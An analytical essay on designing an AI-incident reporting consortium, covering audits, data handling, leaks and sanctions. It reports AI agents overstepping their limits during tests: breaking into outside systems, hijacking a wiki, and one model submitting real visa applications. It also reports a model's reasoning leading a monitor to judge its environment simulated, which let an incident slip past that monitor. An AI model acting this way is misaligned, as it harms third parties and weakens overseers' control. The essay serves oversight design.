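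An AI consortium would want both kinds of information. Automatic recording looks feasible even at large scale. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Uber has a tool that reconstructs everything an agent did and why, and runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Telling which sessions matter is harder. In Anthropic's large search, software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records. Claude then reviewed those records, and the result was four incidents. A feed that sent every flag straight to the consortium would overwhelm it with false alarms.

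It would make more sense for each member to run the same agreed search on its own records and submit three numbers: how many records it searched, how many the software flagged, and how many proved to be incidents. This would make a report of no incidents much more informative. The evaluator METR (2026) effectively made such a report in August, when it announced that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its tests. The statement is careful, but readers can't tell from it how much METR searched.

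Aviation regulators specify what an airliner's crash recorder must store, while AI developers decide for themselves what to log. For models that people download and run on their own computers, the developer may have no logs. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, and that half of downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. A consortium of developers could have perfect records of its members' own tests and still know very little about these tools and agents.

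Reports from a developer's staff would be the equivalent of the written accounts. An engineer may know about an escape that the monitoring missed, or one that a manager decided was too minor to count. Judging by NASA's system, individuals should send such reports to somebody with no power over them. If a consortium's board consists of its members' executives, the engineer's own employer helps to run it, so an outside custodian should receive the reports. Even then, removing the engineer's name may not be enough, because if only five people worked on a test, their employer could probably guess who described it.

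### Estimating how many reports are missing

To estimate how many incidents went unreported, a consortium can adapt a method biologists use to count fish. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch and check what proportion are marked. Here, the members' reports are the first catch and an audit is the second.

Suppose that members file 40 reports in a year. An audit of all of them then finds 20 reportable events, of which 12 were among those reports. Members seem to have reported 12 of every 20 events, or 60%, so the 40 reports imply a total of 40 ÷ 0.6, or about 67. In general, if *R* is the number of reports, *A* the number of events the audit found and *M* the number that appear in both, the estimated total is

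*R* × *A* / *M* = 40 × 20 / 12 ≈ 67.

About 27 events therefore went unreported. The auditors found eight of them and missed the other 19 or so.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If the auditors had found a different 20 events, more or fewer of them might have been in the files. A standard 95% margin of error puts the reporting rate between 39% and 78%, which means a total of between about 51 and 103 events. The consortium could say with some confidence that reports were missing, but it could not tell whether it was missing a dozen or sixty.

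The method also assumes that the audit and the reports are independent, so that auditors are no more likely to find a reported event than an unreported one. This will often be false. An escape that sets off alarms is easy for both the member and the auditors to detect, but both may miss one that doesn't. Suppose there were 33 events beyond the estimated 67, and that these left no trace in any log. Neither the members nor the auditors could have detected them, so the three figures would still be 40, 20 and 12, and the estimate would still be 67. The true total would be 100, and the true reporting rate 40%.

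The estimate can also be too high. If auditors mostly follow up tips about unreported events, they will find few events that are already in the files. An audit that found 20 events, only four of them already reported, would give an estimate of 200 even if the real total were 67.

For example, Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. Its second covered 481 million records and found four, including the original three. The formula estimates a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents, so none appears to be missing. But the same company ran both searches and looked for the same kind of event, so they were far from independent. Anthropic also tested a newer type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The second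 search did catch that incident, but a model reviewing another model's records may still be misled by the same argument, and a second pass by the same reviewer won't help.

A random audit would not solve this, because serious incidents are rare. If each of the seven runs left one record among the 481 million, an auditor who read a million records chosen at random would have about a 1.5% chance of finding any of them. Auditors have to search selectively, and they should choose sources that fail in different ways from the member's own monitoring. A firewall's log of outgoing connections, an engineer's memory and a victim's server records are unlikely to all miss the same event.

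### How the 2026 breakouts came to light

Between July and October 2026, several cases became public in which AI agents reached real systems during tests. These cases show which methods of checking reports would have worked.

| Case | Who found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, during the attack | July 21 |
| Claude models break into three organisations' systems | Anthropic, in a search of old test records | July 30, three to four months after the earliest |
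| Claude Mythos 5 acts without authorisation in a British government test | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test | August 4 |
| OpenAI's agents hijack a German-language wiki | Reuters made it public; OpenAI already knew | Early September |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | September 9, seven to eight months later |
| A Claude model files 20 visa applications | Anthropic, which told the government | October, about five months after the first |

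Victims do not always notice an incident or trace it to its source. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it, according to *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026). Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed that a Claude model had been in its systems. The public library's own security software removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it, and nobody seems to have connected the package with Anthropic until Anthropic went through its records. A consortium that relied on comparing members' reports with outside discoveries would have learned about Hugging Face but missed the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July.

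Outsiders did uncover the wiki hijacking. OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had hijacked the wiki and other websites until Reuters reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. In a consortium that required members to report such events, the news story would have been good evidence that OpenAI had withheld a report, because the company already knew about the hijacking.

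Anthropic found its July incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own. It began its search two days after that disclosure, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. Matias and Zhang note that developers quickly found similar, previously undisclosed incidents at other firms. The companies already had this information in their records but had not looked for it.

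When a member reports a serious incident, a consortium could require every other member to search its own records for the same kind of event and report the result within, say, two weeks, even if it found nothing. This would probably uncover more than annual audits, and would cost much less, because members would know what to look for.

Members would still make mistakes. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it had not identified one set of records as having internet access. Staff came across these records in August while assembling material for METR's investigation, so in this case preparing for an outside review was enough to find the missed incident.

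The visa applications show how a company can truthfully report that a search found nothing more and still have incidents to disclose. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form could not load it, so it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It did this 20 times in May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that the applications were incomplete, and that the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. It is debatable whether SAFE would cover the applications, since anyone may open a public form. Anthropic reported in September that its large search had found nothing further, but that statement covered only cases at least as severe as the four break-ins. The consortium should require members to state the severity threshold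 they used in every search.

In the British test, the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The evaluator reported the incident and the developer confirmed it. A consortium that admits both evaluators and developers can sometimes compare two separately written reports on the same event. This helps only if at least one of them notices the problem, and at Irregular's test site, neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew that the machines were online.

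Existing laws that require incident reports did little to reveal these cases. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI firms themselves. California officials said that the Hugging Face breakout fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

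### What an outside reviewer can establish

A consortium could send auditors to its members, as the American nuclear industry's private safety body sends inspectors to power plants. METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much such audits depend on their terms. METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk assessment, not looking for missing incidents, but an incident auditor would face many of the same obstacles.

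The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), rested entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could judge whether the company's conclusion followed from its evidence. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and training meant to restrain the models, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

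Even a review confined to one document was useful. The reviewers could compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones, and explain which of its reasons they found convincing. They could not tell whether the document was complete, because they had only what the company had chosen to include. They were also not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions. Even so, if a company can veto reviews, the public may only ever see the ones it finds acceptable. An auditor working for a consortium should at least be able to tell the other members that a company has blocked or cut a report.

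METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR was free to disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing text. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The two reviews dealt with different risks, so the sharper disagreement in November can't simply be attributed to better access.

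The agreement for METR's investigation of the four break-ins goes further. METR can read records from outside the period in which the incidents occurred, so it can look for incidents that Anthropic didn't report. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators, which gives them a protected way to mention such incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Few consortia could investigate every report this thoroughly, so they would have to reserve such investigations for the worst incidents and for members whose reports looked suspicious.

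### Totals from encrypted data

Some members might share more if nobody, including the consortium's staff, could read what they submitted. Researchers at MIT built a system for this, SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), which calculates totals from data that stays encrypted.

Each company creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the companies combine their public keys into one joint public key. Each company encrypts its figures with the joint key and sends them to a central computer. The encryption is *homomorphic*, which means that adding two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted form of their sum. The computer can therefore work out a total without reading any company's figures. The companies decrypt only the total, and doing so requires all of their secret keys.

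*SCRAM* (De Castro, Lo, Reynolds and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the system with six large companies. One calculation measured how widely the companies had adopted 171 security measures. Another linked the financial losses from 49 security incidents to the measures that had failed. The companies learned which failures had cost the group the most without revealing their own losses to one another or to MIT. An AI consortium could use the same technique to count how many escapes began with an internet connection that should have been closed, even if no member would admit to one under its own name.

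The encryption hides the figures but doesn't ensure that they are true. Suppose that three developers had two, zero and seven escapes, for a total of nine. If the third developer enters one instead of seven, the computer will report a total of three, and nobody will be able to tell that a figure was wrong, let alone which one. The system could reject impossible entries, such as negative numbers, but one escape is possible, so it would accept that entry. With ordinary reports, a rival might have wondered why such a large developer had so few incidents.

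However, the third developer has less reason to lie, because nobody can blame it for its figure of seven. Secrecy is imperfect in such a small group, since the first developer can subtract its own two escapes from the total of nine and conclude that the others had seven between them. A consortium could discourage false entries by choosing a member at random after each calculation and having an outside auditor compare that member's encrypted figure with its logs. The auditor would need to see the member's data, and could still miss incidents that were never logged.

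## Rules on handling shared data, and what happens when members leak it

The more complete an incident report is, the more harm it can do if it leaks. Suppose a developer reports that an agent escaped from a test through a weakness that still exists elsewhere in the developer's systems. A dishonest employee at a rival could sell the details to an attacker, or an executive there could tell a customer or a journalist. Even readers who keep the report secret might learn that the developer has an unreleased model and roughly what it can do, and they can't forget this when they plan their next model.

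A consortium can lower these risks by circulating less detail, but other members may need the details it removes. In the earlier payoff model, where each report lowered the reporting member's payoff by 6 and raised every other member's by 2, the consortium had to catch 37.5% of withheld reports to keep reporting stable. Redaction helps if it reduces the loss to 4 and the gain to 1.5, because the required rate falls to about 29%. But if it reduces the gain to 1, reporting is stable only if detection is certain, because members would lose so little by being expelled.

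### Labels, need-to-know limits and embargoes

Many security groups use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of four labels for how far recipients may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the standard and says in *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* that the protocol is meant to make sensitive information easier to share. RED information is only for the individuals taking part in the exchange. AMBER information may go to the recipient's organisation and its clients, GREEN to the wider community, and CLEAR to anyone.

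CISA's *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the current version added a fifth marking, AMBER+STRICT, which keeps information within the recipient's organisation. An AI consortium would need this marking because a cloud provider's clients may include the reporting developer's competitors.

The labels work only if recipients obey them, and a large company can violate one by accident. On the linux-distros list, one participant argued in 2017 that a secret entered in a bug tracker open to all staff might as well be public. Solar Designer, the list's host, thought this was an exaggeration but agreed that such an entry would break the list's need-to-know rule. AI developers' own AI agents may also be able to read internal files and could repeat a report to someone who has no right to see it.

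An *embargo* keeps information secret until a set date or event. On the Linux list, the embargo on a flaw ends as soon as a fix is public, since attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Kernel maintainers prefer to publish a fix without mentioning security and stay quiet while it spreads. Solar Designer (2022), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*, describes a conflict between these practices. An experienced kernel maintainer had sent someone with a new flaw to the list, knowing that this person rejected its policy and expecting that members wouldn't enforce it. One member tried to enforce it, but this led to no agreement, and people felt discouraged from enforcing the policy at all. Solar Designer considered five responses, from an exception for the kernel to closing the list, and liked none of them.

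Embargoes on AI flaws are harder to end because there may be no fix to wait for. A developer can block one wording of a jailbreak while close variants still work, and if a model can help design a pathogen, no patch makes that knowledge safe to publish. A consortium could lift the embargo on a jailbreak once every member has tested its defences, or on a set date if some members are slow. It might have to restrict some capability findings indefinitely and review them every year.

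### A European rulebook

The Cyber Information and Intelligence Sharing Initiative (CIISI-EU) shows how these controls fit together. Its members include operators of Europe's financial infrastructure, central banks, the EU's cybersecurity agency and Europol. The Euro Cyber Resilience Board's *Cyber Information & Intelligence Sharing Initiative* (2020) contains its rules and uses an older version of the labels, with WHITE instead of CLEAR. The last column below lists ways an AI consortium might apply these rules.

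| Label | Who may see the information | Possible AI material |
|---|---|---|
| RED | The people at the meeting, or the one person who received the document | The developer's name and details of an unreleased model |
| AMBER | Members' staff and contractors who need it in order to act and have no conflict of interest | Traces that an escaped agent leaves in logs |
| GREEN | Others in the security community, but not the web, and vendors only if the source agrees | A general account of how a test environment failed |
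| WHITE | Anyone | Advice on running tests safely |

The member that supplies information chooses its label. If the member doesn't choose one, the information is AMBER and the member's identity is RED. A recipient may use AMBER information only to protect itself or its affiliates, which rules out using it to win customers.

The Board warns that RED makes information hard to act on and asks members to use the label as little as possible. It also treats technical indicators in a RED message, such as the address of a hostile server, as the less restrictive AMBER unless they can be traced to a particular member. A bank can therefore block the server without its security team learning who was attacked. Members can also share in stages, sending a full incident report to one trusted peer and a redacted version to everyone else.

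Regulators may not join. Central banks may join only as operators of financial systems, and must keep their security staff separate from their supervisory staff as far as the law permits. Nobody takes minutes of the monthly calls.

If a member breaks the rules, another member can complain confidentially to the secretariat, which establishes the facts and may give a warning. If the problem continues, the whole community discusses it. As a last resort, a simple majority can expel the member, which must then delete all the data it obtained and gets no refund for that year.

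This procedure looks too slow for a serious leak. It does not provide for suspending a suspected member during the inquiry, so a leaker could keep reading the shared data. The secretariat is a member elected for 18 months, so in an AI consortium one developer might have to investigate a direct competitor. The remaining members must also cover an expelled member's share of the costs for any further years under contract, which gives them a small reason not to expel anyone. The rulebook is not legally binding, so a victim of a leak could not sue under it.

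### Why removing names protects little

Hiding the source of an incident report works better in a large group than in a small one. In a consortium of six developers, a reader at one firm can rule out their own firm, so each of the other five starts with a 20% chance of being the source. If the report mentions a testing contractor and only two of the five use one, each of those two has a 50% chance. If one of them runs four times as many tests as the other, and every test is equally likely to go wrong, its chance of being the source rises to 80%.

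The consortium could delete the mention of the contractor, but that may be the most useful part. After Anthropic's July break-ins, for example, rivals that used outside testers needed to know a contractor was involved.

The European exception for indicators would also help less here, because the names of internal tools, a model's version and even the way an agent writes commands could identify its developer. Under the CIISI-EU rule, these traces would stay RED, so the recipient could not give them to the colleagues who search its logs.

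Publishing reports in batches that mix several firms' incidents would hide the source better but would be too slow for urgent warnings. A small consortium should probably rely mainly on its rules against misuse and assume that members will guess which firm filed a report. Removing the firm's name is still worthwhile, because a report that reaches a journalist or a plaintiff will then be weaker evidence against any one company.

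### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft has tested such rules for longer than almost anyone. It normally releases security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, and attackers then compare the old and new software to find the flaws. In 2008 it set up the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to tell security vendors about the flaws before each release, so that their products could block attacks that same day. Van Horenbeeck (2012), whose team ran the programme, explained that partners received a technical description of each flaw, instructions for detecting attacks, and a *proof of concept*, a file that triggers the flaw without doing anything malicious.

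To join under the current rules, a company must sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell products that actively protect Microsoft's customers, and build its own protections from the data. It must show that it can keep the data secret until release, and it may not make tools for attacking networks. It must also disclose any obligation to report flaws to third parties. Microsoft then assigns each partner to one of four tiers.

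| Tier | Notice before the monthly release | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Partners under mandatory-disclosure laws or policies |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Partners with no such obligation |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced partners that share threat data and deploy protections effectively |
| Validate | Not published | Invited partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

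Partners send comments on the data ten days after each release, and by day 30 they report which flaws they built protections for and how those protections performed. Partners that fall short risk suspension or expulsion. The day-30 report also shows whether a partner still needs early details, since one that builds no protections has no good reason to receive them.

#### The 2012 leak

In March 2012 Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. About two days later, code that could crash unpatched machines appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised data from the original submission in the code, along with the string "MSRC11678", a reference to Microsoft's Security Response Center. According to SC Media's *Exploit for gaping Microsoft RDP hole may have gotten help*, Auriemma concluded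 that Microsoft had written the code for internal tests and that it had probably leaked while Microsoft was sharing it with partners. A Microsoft employee could also have leaked it. The bug-buying service that had passed the flaw to Microsoft denied any part in the leak.

Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof of Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012) that details of the code appeared to match what partners had received. In May, Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* that a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had breached its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had removed it.

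The string pointed to Microsoft but not to any particular partner, so Microsoft must have had other evidence against DPTech. Microsoft would not describe that evidence or say exactly what the firm had done, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*. The motive was also unknown, and SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* reports that attempts to contact the firm failed.

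#### Suspected leaks in 2021 and 2025

In early 2021, hackers used flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server, to compromise more than 60,000 systems. Some Microsoft partners had received proof-of-concept code on February 23. A second wave of attacks began around February 28, two days before the fix, and some of the tools used resembled that code, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Security Affairs' *Is there a link between Microsoft Exchange exploits and PoC code*.

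TechCentral reported that Microsoft's inquiry focused on at least two Chinese partners, and that four members said they had given Microsoft detailed logs of their network activity. Microsoft had sometimes put watermarks, hidden marks that identify a copy, in the data it sent to partners, but it was unclear whether it had done so that February.

A leak from a partner could explain the second wave but not the first. Nick Weaver, quoted in Schneier's *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2021), notes that defenders had detected attacks on January 5 and 6, weeks before any partner got the code. The attackers may instead have guessed that a fix was coming and hurried to use the flaws while they could. According to Breaking Defense's *How Did Multiple Threat Groups Know About Exchange Patches Before Release* (2021), Microsoft was also looking at DEVCORE, the Taiwanese firm that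 had told it about the flaws. In a statement carried by Gizmodo, Microsoft said it had seen no sign of an internal leak and promised consequences for any guilty partner, but it has not publicly named one.

Four years later, attackers breached more than 400 organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft had notified its partners on June 24, July 3 and July 7, 2025, and the attacks began on July 7, a day before the first fixes. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which had handled Auriemma's flaw, called a leak by a member "the likeliest scenario" in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The timing is suspicious, but researchers had known about the flaw since May, so the attackers could have learned of it elsewhere. Microsoft spoke of "multiple working theories" and did not comment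 on its investigation's findings.

#### The limits on Chinese members

In July 2025 Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to program participants in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. Since 2021 Chinese law has required companies and researchers who find a flaw to report it to a ministry within 48 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). The Wire China's *Microsoft’s Hacking Headache* (2025) cites research indicating that China's foreign intelligence service can read those reports.

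Microsoft said at the time that these firms would get only a general written description, and only when it released the fixes. Its current rules give them general information six hours before the fixes. A firm that took the full 48 hours to report to the ministry would do so well after the fix was public, though it could report sooner.

Under the new rule, Microsoft doesn't have to accuse anyone or prove who leaked, which it had struggled to do. But the rule penalises honest firms along with dishonest ones, and does nothing about informal pressure. A former member told Bloomberg in 2021 that many participants, not only Chinese ones, were presumed to have at least informal ties to their home country's security services. A programme that excludes firms for political reasons can also lose some of its best members. Microsoft removed the Chinese firm Qihoo 360 in 2020, after the United States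 put the firm under export controls, though it had named Qihoo 360 among the programme's top contributors a year earlier.

One established leak and two suspected ones in 17 years is not many for a programme with about 80 members. If each member had a 2% chance of leaking a given report, as the earlier illustration assumed, about 80% of reports would leak. Members have evidently been far more careful than that, unless most leaks went unnoticed. But a single leak can do enormous damage, so the low number of leaks is not very reassuring.

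### Jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities

Microsoft's partners usually have to keep vulnerability details secret for no more than a few weeks, because a fix is coming. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and each company will fix its own at a different speed or fail to fix it. Consortium members would therefore be holding something like Microsoft's proof-of-concept code, but with no set date for a complete fix.

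An AI consortium could adopt Microsoft's distinction between a description and working code. It could tell every member what kind of jailbreak it had received and which safeguards the jailbreak defeats, but give the working prompt only to members that need it to fix their safeguards. Better still, a trusted custodian could try the prompt on every member's model and tell each member only its own result. Members whose models resisted the prompt would never need to see it. However, the custodian's collection of prompts would be an attractive target for thieves.

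Watermarks take little enough effort to use on every sensitive report. If three sentences each come in two versions, there are eight combinations, enough to give each of six members a different text. The consortium could then match a leaked copy to the member who received it. This would have helped in 2012, when somebody posted the code itself. It would not help if a thief removed the watermark by paraphrasing the report, or if an attacker used the method without publishing any text. Two members could also find the differences by comparing copies. Even a clear match would identify only the copy, because an outsider might have stolen it from an honest member.

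The finding that a model has a dangerous capability may itself need to be kept secret. A report that an unreleased model can carry out a difficult step in making a weapon would show criminals which model to try to steal, and rivals how far its developer had got. Other developers often need only the type of danger and a description of the test to check their own models. The model's name, its answers and the prompts that produced them could stay RED, visible only to a few named specialists at each member. The Frontier Model Forum plans to circulate some material that it considers too hazardous to publish, and would need a tier of this kind.

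Microsoft's question about reporting obligations is also worth asking every member, wherever it is based. American and European developers may be legally required to tell their own governments about some dangers, and a firm should know which recipients might have to pass its report on before it chooses a label.

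## Expulsion and lesser penalties

A consortium that catches a member withholding or leaking reports can impose only the penalties the member accepted on joining. It has about seven to choose from.

| Penalty | What the member loses | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Very little | A firm that broke the rule on purpose can ignore it |
| Disclosure to other members | Its standing among its peers | A rival may tell customers |
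| Reduced access | The more sensitive reports | The member may file less in return |
| Fine | Money | A large developer will hardly notice it |
| Suspension | All ordinary reports for a fixed time | Others may lose the member's reports too |
| Expulsion | All ordinary reports for good | The firm no longer has to follow any of the rules |
| Public naming | The trust of customers and investors | It may reveal the incident and prompt a lawsuit |

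Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, ranks the penalties open to American trade associations, with peer pressure near the mild end, followed by disclosure to peers, expulsion, public disclosure and mandatory fines. For AI developers, fines might rank much lower, because a sum that would ruin an independent evaluator is trivial to Google. Fines may also worry competition authorities. Lenox (2003) points out in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that a member can escape a private penalty by leaving. A deposit would be harder to escape, since the consortium would already hold the money.

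### Ostrom's case for starting small

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities share fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation water. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she observed that communities whose arrangements had lasted for generations usually punished a first offence lightly and increased the penalty for serious or repeated offences. In one Japanese village, guards who caught someone harvesting from common land out of season could demand cash and saké on the spot. The village kept the harvest, and the offender had to pay a fine to get their tools and horse back. The village could also banish people, but seldom did.

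Ostrom argues that people will follow a burdensome rule as long as they believe most others do too. A small penalty shows the offender that somebody is watching and reassures everyone else that cheats get caught. It also allows for someone who broke the rule in an emergency or misunderstood it, and who might turn against the whole arrangement if the penalty were severe.

Small penalties worked alongside several other conditions. Everyone knew who belonged and what each person could take from the resource. The rules suited local circumstances, and most people bound by them could help change them. The monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. Members could settle disputes quickly and cheaply, and the government let them organise themselves.

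An AI consortium could meet most of these conditions, but monitoring would be much harder because developers can't see a rival's test logs the way villagers can see a neighbour's cow on the pasture. If the consortium rarely detects withholding, a light first penalty would do little to deter it. Villagers also depended on the commons for their living, whereas a leading developer could leave a consortium and lose only some useful warnings.

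Ostrom's graduated sanctions fit best where members can easily see a lapse and the offender has reason to correct it. The consortium might send a private warning after a member's first late report, tell the other members after the second, and reduce the offender's access after the third. Because the sanctions also depend on how serious the offense is, the consortium could immediately suspend a member that deliberately sold a report.

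### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation with almost no penalties. In 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released gas that killed thousands of people, which damaged the reputation of every chemical company. In 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

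Each company set its own targets and sent the association a yearly assessment of its own progress, signed by its chief executive. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel any member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody through the 1990s.

#### Members' pollution

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this lenient approach worked. They used a government inventory that records toxic emissions from factories whether or not the owner belongs to the programme. Their data covered 3,606 chemical factories, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic.

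For each year, they predicted a factory's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry. A factory that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its type. They averaged these scores across each firm's factories and measured how the average changed from year to year.

Firms that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict, although large and well-known firms also joined more often. In the simpler analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, based on firms that joined or left during the period, showed no significant difference. Few firms did either, so this test was weak, but neither analysis showed any sign that membership helped. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members'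 pace did not change.

The comparison could still make the programme look less effective than it was. If firms that found pollution hardest to cut joined to get help, they would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using facts about a firm's other plants. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure in New Jersey makes Dow clean up a plant there, Responsible Care becomes cheaper or more attractive for the whole company. That pressure should have no direct effect on a Dow plant in Louisiana, so any change in Louisiana is more likely to come from membership.

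The published study followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants emitted 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress. The earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, mostly found no difference. The evidence that the programme brought no benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

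#### Members' accidents

The same two researchers reached a much more favourable result on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, also found a reduction, but of only 0.66 accidents.

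A likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion hurts the plant's owner first, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies had their own reasons to use what they learned about preventing accidents, even though nobody would punish them for ignoring it.

#### Outside certification

In its early years Responsible Care had neither penalties nor compulsory outside checks, so its record from those years can't show which it needed more. The association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents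 at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

These results give little reason to rely on certification alone, though they don't prove that it achieved nothing. They may be partly explained by what certifiers examined. According to Nash, reviewers in the earlier voluntary checks confirmed that a company had, for instance, a documented plan for a transport accident, but didn't assess whether the plan was any good. Likewise, an auditor who confirms that an AI developer has a procedure for reporting incidents may learn little about whether the developer reports them.

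#### Programmes that expelled members

The most direct evidence on penalties comes from a 2003 study by Lenox and Nash, as summarised by Lenox. The study compared four trade programmes using data on more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one programme tended to attract dirtier firms, and another cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

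Four programmes are too few to establish that expulsions made the difference, and Lenox presents the link as speculation. The chemical distributors' association, which expelled members, also had an unusual motive to be strict. Nash explains that chemical manufacturers were already inspecting their distributors, and the distributors wanted a single audit that all their suppliers would accept. A distributor that left the programme might have had trouble with its suppliers as well as its trade association.

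The distributors' record still shows which offences a private body finds easiest to punish. In 1992 the association suspended several companies for missing a self-assessment deadline. In 1995 it removed three that refused a review of their written policies, and it later removed nine that refused an on-site audit. All of these companies had failed to submit to a check, which is far easier to prove than bad environmental practice.

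A consortium for AI incidents could apply the same idea. It may struggle to prove that a developer hid an agent's escape, but it can easily prove that the developer missed a quarterly statement or turned an auditor away. If refusing an audit brought a lighter penalty than concealing an incident, a member that had concealed one would refuse the audit.

### How far the chemical evidence applies

Cutting pollution and reporting an incident both burden the firm that does them and mostly benefit others. The pollution studies are therefore a good reason to worry about any consortium whose members assess themselves and face no penalties. The accident study is more relevant to how members use the reports they receive. It suggests that firms may learn from one another willingly, and that a consortium needs penalties mainly to make members file reports.

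In some ways an AI consortium should do better than Responsible Care. Chemical companies promised to improve at their own pace, so it was hard to tell when one had broken its promise, while a developer that conceals a reportable event has clearly broken a rule. Six firms may also put more pressure on one another than 180 did. And a consortium can cut off access to incident reports that its members want, whereas much of what Responsible Care offered was a better reputation.

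The chemical programme's failure was visible because the government recorded emissions from members and non-members alike, which let outsiders compare them. Nobody keeps a comparable record of AI incidents, so a failing AI consortium could look successful for years. King and Lenox warned that such a comparison would be almost impossible in many industries.

### Whether members would expel anyone

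Expulsion also deprives the remaining members of the expelled firm's reports. In the earlier payoff model, shrinking from six members to five halves each remaining member's gain per round and raises the share of withheld reports the consortium has to catch from 37.5% to 75%. After a second expulsion, the remaining four firms would gain nothing by reporting to one another.

Those figures assume that the expelled firm had been contributing. The others lose nothing by removing a member that withheld everything, and they are better off without one that leaks. Microsoft could drop a partner that leaked without losing much, because Microsoft itself supplied the secrets. It is much harder to expel a large developer that files many valuable reports but hides its worst incident. If that developer supplies half of the consortium's useful reports, the others must give up that half to punish one omission.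 The developer will know this and may reasonably expect to get away with the omission.

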